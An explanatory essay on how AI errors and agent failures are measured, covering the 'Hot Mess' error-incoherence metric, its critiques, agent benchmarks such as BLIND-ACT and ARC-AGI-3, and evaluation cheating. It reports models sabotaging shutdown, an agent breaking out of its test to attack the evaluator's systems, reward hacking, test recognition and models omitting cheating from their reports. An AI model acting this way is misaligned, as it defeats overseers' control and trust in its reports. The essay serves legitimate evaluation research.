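Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. An archer whose arrows all land close together to the left of the target has a large bias and little variance, while one whose arrows land all around the target has the reverse. Hägele and colleagues read bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance as a sign of pursuing none. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance:

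error-incoherence = sum of variances over all questions ÷ sum of errors over all questions

A score of 0 means that all the error is systematic, and a score of 1 means that none of it is. Because the score is a share of the total error, it is meant to describe what a system's errors are like, not how common they are.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, whose weights anyone can download. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. The tests included hard science questions, general knowledge questions, 500 bugs in real software to fix, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

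The clearest finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer and on repairs that took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each science question in half by reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

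This doesn't show that long reasoning scatters the answers, because a model may reason for longer on attempts where two answers are already closely matched. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small variations accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them, but they didn't investigate the mechanism. Setting a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for most of the models.

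Error-incoherence fell on easy knowledge questions as the Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3.

It rose more clearly in an artificial task. The researchers took an optimiser, a procedure that improves something step by step, and had it descend to the lowest point of a simple mathematical valley from thousands of starting points. They trained small networks to predict its next step and then let the networks descend by themselves. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. (These networks always took the step they rated likeliest,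 so the variance was between starting points and not between repeated tries.)

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### A test passed nine times in ten

For software repairs, the measure is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability p. A pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the target is 1. Then:

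- Each failure misses the target by 1, so the average squared error is 1 − p.
- The average score is p, so bias² is (1 − p)².
- The variance is p(1 − p).
- Error-incoherence is p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p), which is p.

| How often the model passes | Squared error | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One time in ten | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
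| Nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the success rate. For several tests with equal weight, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the test were run again. If a model passes one test nine times in ten and always fails another, its error-incoherence is 0.09 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.08. The figure is low because most of the model's failures are on the test it never passes.

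This score helps show whether trying again is worthwhile, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has an aim. Code hardly ever passes a demanding test by accident, so a model that passes nine times in ten is almost certainly trying to write code that works. Yet it scores 0.9, close to the end of the scale that is supposed to indicate no aim. A model that always fails scores 0, as if it were consistently pursuing something else. It would score 0 even if it wrote different nonsense every time, because the test records only that the code failed.

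The incoherence scores also rank the goalkeepers in a strange order, because the highest score goes to the one whose dives give the best evidence that she is trying to save the shot. She has a three-in-four chance of diving the correct way and scores 0.75. The goalkeeper who tries but can't read run-ups scores 0.5, and so does the one who tosses a coin. The one who reads every run-up backwards scores 0, and so does the one who has taken a bribe.

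Error-incoherence can also either rise or fall when a model improves. Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, which reduced variance without changing bias. With nine answers and a success rate of 0.9, averaging would leave bias² at 0.01 and cut variance from 0.09 to 0.01, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. But the majority answer of the nine would be right 99.9% of the time, and using it would raise error-incoherence to 0.999.

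### Why larger models can score higher

Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran invented sets of answers through the code that Hägele and colleagues released. A model that picked the right answer eight times out of nine scored 1.000, while one that picked the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scored 0.125. A model that spread its nine answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, lower than the model that was nearly always right.

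This happens because the main version of the measure for these questions uses logarithms, which make the "average" answer almost identical to the most common one. If the most common answer is right, there is almost no bias, and nearly all the error counts as variance. Over a whole set of questions, Graham and colleagues show that roughly

error-incoherence = answers that differ from the model's usual answer ÷ answers that differ from the correct one

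Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. On five of them it gives the same wrong answer every time, and on the other five it gives the right answer seven times in ten. It departs from its usual answer 15 times and is wrong 65 times, so its incoherence score is 15/65, or about 0.23. A larger model gives the right answer nine times in ten on every question. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong only those 10 times, so it scores 1. The larger model is more consistent and more accurate, yet its incoherence score is much higher.

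Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often an answer differs from the model's usual one. On the hardest fifth of the knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of the three families. The same was true on the science questions. This is strong evidence against the idea that larger models give more scattered answers to hard questions.

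It is much weaker evidence against the finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, so if error-incoherence only rose and fell with accuracy, it would have fallen on those questions, but it rose.

### Unable, or aiming at something else

A steady error can come from inability as well as from a wrong aim. This is the most important objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper. The critic's example is the networks that imitated an optimiser. The smaller ones had a large bias because they lost the path and came to rest in the wrong place, not because they preferred it. If larger networks have less bias because they can follow the path for longer, that tells us little about whether capable systems will have the right goals.

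The critic added that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted this in his reply. He said he was confused by the contrast between ability and "propensity" in the critic's main objection, because a propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, and a lack of ability could cause such a tendency.

He is right about the word, but this doesn't answer the objection. If bias means any steady tendency to err, it includes inability, so it isn't the same as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, which is how the paper describes it. Hägele and colleagues do divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the second is the gap between that objective and what its designers wanted. But a model that can't meet its training objective and one that is aiming at something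 else would both add to the first part.

One could tell a consistent mistake from an aim by changing the circumstances. If the assistant books the ten o'clock train because it overlooks the nine o'clock in the timetable, pointing out the nine o'clock should solve the problem. If it wants the ten o'clock, it will probably book it anyway, and look for another way to travel at ten when that train is full. Repeating an identical request can't reveal this difference. A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post in which Sohl-Dickstein first proposed his idea, made the related point that a thermostat responds very consistently but appears to pursue a goal only in a narrow range of situations. If a lamp underneath it kept it warm, it would leave the room cold.

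The paper's reading is easier to defend when a system is known to be competent. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one reader argued that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually find the best way to reach it and use that each time, so its failures would be consistent. A system that picked a new goal every day would keep undoing its own work. Scattered failures would therefore be some evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems right, but it requires separate evidence that the system is competent. It also doesn't make consistent failures evidence of a wrong goal when a system may be unable to do better.

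### Scattered answers from an agent with an aim

Scatter doesn't always indicate a lack of aim either. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that the best strategy in a game is often random. A penalty taker who wants to score varies her shots, because if she always shot left, goalkeepers would soon wait for the ball there.

Graham and colleagues describe two other innocent causes of scattered errors, the first of which is ambiguous instructions. In one experiment, models told to finish a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down often sabotaged the shutdown. Most of this sabotage stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models had apparently interpreted the unclear instructions differently in different runs.

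Indifference can also make answers vary. Someone who has no preference between tea and coffee but has to name one may give a different answer each day. When researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, the choices varied, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sonnet 4 switched between two options almost every time it had to answer a safety question about being disconnected. It may have had no stable goal, or just no strong view about that question.

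To exclude these causes as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions, most with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

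By contrast, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. It gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers when asked who it was. This is a more convincing case of a system with no settled aim, because ambiguity and indifference seem unlikely to explain it. But the training also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 94% to 78%, so some of its contradictions may reflect damaged abilities. Other specially trained models contradicted themselves without any such loss.

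### What the authors conceded

In reply to the critique, one of the paper's authors said that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author added that the paper hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within a single run are related, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said they had written too hastily, but continued to defend the paper.

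The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in many places, although its abstract keeps the old word and the prediction of industrial accidents. In the blog post, which changed more, Hägele and colleagues now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also added that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

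The critic complained that the paper ignores AI systems that deceive people about their aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would produce bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the critic pointed out that a system hiding its aim has a reason to behave well while researchers are testing it. The only errors left to measure would be its unintended mistakes, which could be as scattered as any other system's.

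## Scoring AI agents that fail at their tasks

The usual way to test an AI agent is simpler and takes less work than probes, repeated runs or separate tests of each skill. A tester gives the agent a task and compares the end result with the one she wanted. The run passes only if the two match.

### What a pass or a failure leaves out

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three well-known tests that score only the end result. In AgentBench's database tasks, a program compares the final table with the correct one. WebArena checks websites in much the same way, and GAIA compares only the agent's final answer with the right one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up.

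Failures of very different kinds also get the same score. A standard measure for agents that have to find their way somewhere, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey, is the average over all runs of

S × shortest distance ÷ distance travelled

where S is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes 20 metres to cover a 10-metre route scores 0.5. One that walks nine metres straight towards the goal and stops scores 0, and so does one that never moves. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a more worrying example from Kapoor and colleagues, who found that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card number.

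Some testers score the steps as well as the result. An index by AlShikh and colleagues, also in the survey, gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of chances to use tools. An agent that makes the best use of a tool four times and then fails the task by misusing one scores 0.6.

Scoring only the end result also rewards guessing. Suppose a request mentions a customer called Sarah and the database has four Sarahs. An agent that picks one at random passes a quarter of the time, whereas an agent that stops to ask which one may not pass at all. If a right guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, guessing would average 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so asking would be better.

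In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents working on the company's own research completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

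We can't tell from the 46% success rate why agents failed at the other tasks, or whether they would fail again. The rate could come from agents that always succeed at 46 tasks in a hundred and never at the other 54, or from agents that have a 46% chance at every task. The second kind could eventually complete any task on the list by trying again.

### Pursuing a task and completing it

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) scored what agents set out to do separately from what they completed. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 computer tasks in which simply carrying out the request would be a mistake. In 30 tasks, the problem appears only in context. In one, the agent must copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, but the file contains a death threat. Another 30 leave out something important. For example, the agent must run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder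 holds two scripts, and agents that chose by name often deleted every file. The last 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everybody full access to them.

Nine models worked on a simulated desktop, with at most 15 steps per task. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had shown an intention to go ahead regardless (pursuit) and whether it had fully carried out that intention (completion). Lower is better for both rates. The last column is the completion rate divided by the pursuit rate.

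| Model | Pursued | Completed | Completed ÷ pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 0.61 |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% | 0.51 |

Llama-3.2-11B, a small model from Meta, tried to do the wrong thing in almost nine tasks out of ten but usually failed. A score based only on completed tasks would therefore rank it the safest of the nine models. Claude Opus 4 completed more than twice as many of the tasks as Llama, although it attempted fewer than any other model. With better tools, Llama might succeed in many of the tasks it failed.

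The 15-step limit may explain some of the gap between pursuit and completion, since it would stop a slow agent as well as an unskilled one. The researchers also tried their tasks on several agents and kept only the tasks that reliably produced the behaviour, so 80.8% is not the rate at which agents blunder in ordinary use.

The pursuit figures also depend on o4-mini, which was one of the nine models it judged. Three of the researchers labelled 48 runs by hand, and o4-mini agreed with their majority verdict on pursuit in 45. But all 48 runs came from GPT-4.1, and all three disagreements were on contradictory or impossible tasks. The published figures imply that o4-mini labelled 10 of the 16 runs on such tasks as pursuit, and that the human majority agreed on only seven of those. If o4-mini overcounted pursuit at the same rate for the other models, the average rate on these tasks would be about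 61% rather than the reported 87.4%. Ten runs are too few to make that correction reliable, but they are a reason to treat the reported figure with caution.

### When stopping is the right act

Nearly half of the contradictory or impossible tasks can't be completed. One requires a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space that a computer uses as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. Another requires a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. A tester can't learn anything about an agent from the end result of these tasks unless stopping counts as the right answer.

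The agents differed in when they stopped and what they did before that. Some opened an image editor, loaded a picture and chose the crop tool before noticing that a picture can't measure −400 by −500. Others failed to create the partition through the usual menus and turned to more powerful commands, which sometimes left the simulated computer unable to start. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked for it.

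When Everitt and colleagues knocked down a model's tower, they counted it in the model's favour if it tried another route. Here, trying another route is a fault because the goal can't be reached. Persistence is still evidence that an agent has a goal, but it isn't always good judgement.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing system, which set off a security alert. Under pass-or-fail scoring, this run would get a zero, the same as a run in which the model gave up at once.

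Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that pausing at the right time is a skill. They want agents to stop and ask for exactly what is missing when they lack necessary information, can't confirm that an earlier step worked, or don't have permission for a serious step. In a trial with 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where the agent had permission.

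A test that rewards stopping also has a loophole. An agent that refused every request would score 0% for both pursuit and completion on BLIND-ACT, the best possible result. On τ-bench, another test of agents, a program that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks and beat GPT-4o. Testers could close the loophole by pairing each impossible task with a similar possible one, such as a request for a 2 GB partition, so that an agent would have to tell them apart to do well on both.

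Many agents seem able to recognise a bad request but don't do so unprompted. When Shayegani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to pause before each step and consider whether to proceed, its rate of pursuit fell from 63.3% to 21.1% overall, and from 70% to 13.3% on the contradictory and impossible tasks. The same instruction didn't help Qwen2.5-7B, which may not have been able to recognise what was wrong. Agents also sometimes recognise a problem and proceed anyway. With a similar instruction, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure and named a safer setting, but still typed the insecure one.

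Newer models seem to ask first more often. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 37.6% on a measure of alignment where the previous best was 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

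### Failures that come from the setup

An agent's score can also depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the official figures that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

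The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly at the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the model lost its oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised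 the older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that outside factors can hide a model's competence. They rely on the distinction between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A failure is good evidence of missing competence only if nothing else interfered. With a language model, the obstacle might be the form of the question, a demand unrelated to the skill being tested, or a limit on how much the model can write. People readily make allowances for such obstacles when judging one another, and Millière and Rathkopf think it is a bias not to do the same for machines.

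A poor memory is less clearly an outside factor. ARC Prize points out that the standard setup provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to write down. Someone who forgets everything overnight can still finish a long project if she keeps good notes, so the 70.3% may partly reflect a real weakness at note-taking. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard setup shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built. François Chollet, one of the test's creators, accepts that different settings make comparisons between developers less even. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

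A poor setup can also look like a lack of effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at several settings for how much a model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the model could remember its earlier reasoning, it did almost as well on the low thinking setting as on the maximum. Much of the extra thinking in the standard setup seems to have gone into repeating reasoning the model had already done. A tester who had only the standard scores might instead conclude that the model mostly failed because it didn't think hard enough.

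### Passes gained by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published the rates at which agents exploited loopholes in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan attributes this to training, which rewards models for passing a check whether or not they did the work.

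AISI examined models for cheating on hacking tests and found that all of them sometimes tried it. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. The US standards agency NIST has also found agents that solved tasks with information they weren't supposed to have. People confirmed each case it reported, but NIST warns that it may have missed others.

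A pass gained by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program is not evidence that the agent can do the task, though it might have been able to do it honestly. It isn't a sign of weak agency either, because finding and exploiting the flaw takes skill, and the agent was plainly aiming at something, if only at a pass. Like the bribed tennis player, a cheating agent may achieve its own aim without doing anything the tester wanted.

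Some cheating may instead come from a false belief about the rules. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. When it asked models about what they had done, they often described the action as permitted, and AISI suggests that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

The lowest of Gray Swan's rates may also be an underestimate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, it could cheat more often in ordinary work.

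### Working out why a run failed

A tester can use several checks together to narrow down considerably why an agent failed at a task, though no single check will identify the reason.

1. Check that the task is possible. The surest way is to have a person or a simple program complete it under the same conditions. If the task turns out to be impossible, as when the nine o'clock train is full, the missing result isn't evidence of too little skill or effort. A task that someone else can do may still be impossible with this agent's tools.
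2. Change the setup. The tester can let the agent keep its reasoning, allow it more steps, reword the request or use different software. If the agent then succeeds, it had at least some of the ability all along. If it still fails, she has ruled out only the obstacles she removed. She also has to make sure that the new setup doesn't do part of the work, since a reminder to check the date would rescue an assistant that misreads dates.
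3. Repeat the run without changing anything. An agent that passes nine times out of ten has the ability, and its one failure was probably a slip or bad luck. Five failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time to an agent with a 46% chance of success on each try, so even a few repeats can show that a failure is typical. They can't explain it, because a consistent error (a low error-incoherence) can come from inability as well as from a different aim.
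4. Test the parts alone, as Everitt and colleagues did with their blocks. An assistant that can find the right date, search the timetable and fill in the booking form probably doesn't lack any of the basic skills. It may still be bad at combining them, or may not have tried. If it fails at one part, the tester knows where the trouble lies but not whether more effort would have fixed it. If she has access to the model's activations, a probe might add some evidence about what it believed.
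5. Vary the incentive and keep the task the same. If the agent does better when more depends on the result, it wasn't doing its best before. If nothing changes, it may be unable to do better, or it may not care about the incentive.
6. Read the record of what the agent did, and look for correction and persistence. An assistant that notices it has opened Sunday's timetable and goes back to Saturday's is almost certainly trying to book the right train. One that never visits the railway's website probably isn't trying to book any train. But a clean record with no corrections may only mean that nothing went wrong until the end.

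Varying the incentive would help most with the goalkeepers. With a large bonus for every save, the one who was tossing a coin should start to watch the run-up, and the bribed one should start to save shots if the bonus is bigger than the bribe. The one who can't read run-ups will still dive the right way only half the time, and the one who reads them backwards will still dive the wrong way. But a goalkeeper whose bribe is bigger than the bonus will also keep diving the wrong way, so the bonus won't distinguish him from the one who reads run-ups backwards.

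Offering an AI agent a bonus is harder, so testers usually just tell it that the result matters. Such instructions tend to change more than the incentive. The instruction that made Claude Opus 4 more careful told it to think about safety and feasibility, so it may have worked by reminding the model what to look for. A cleaner comparison would use two instructions that differ only in how much is at stake.

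Records are informative, but testers can misread them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined the moves and the models' reasoning in 160 games, because a score usually shows only whether a model passed or failed. A model's account of its conduct is weaker evidence than the conduct itself. The models that cheated in AISI's tests often didn't mention it in their reasoning, and when asked, they said cheating was wrong less than half the time. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

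Even an accurate record may not reveal the cause of a failure. When OpenAI's researchers first read GPT-5.6 Sol's games, they saw a player that thought for a long time about every move, made little progress, and didn't seem very bright. They understood the problem only after they looked at the software.
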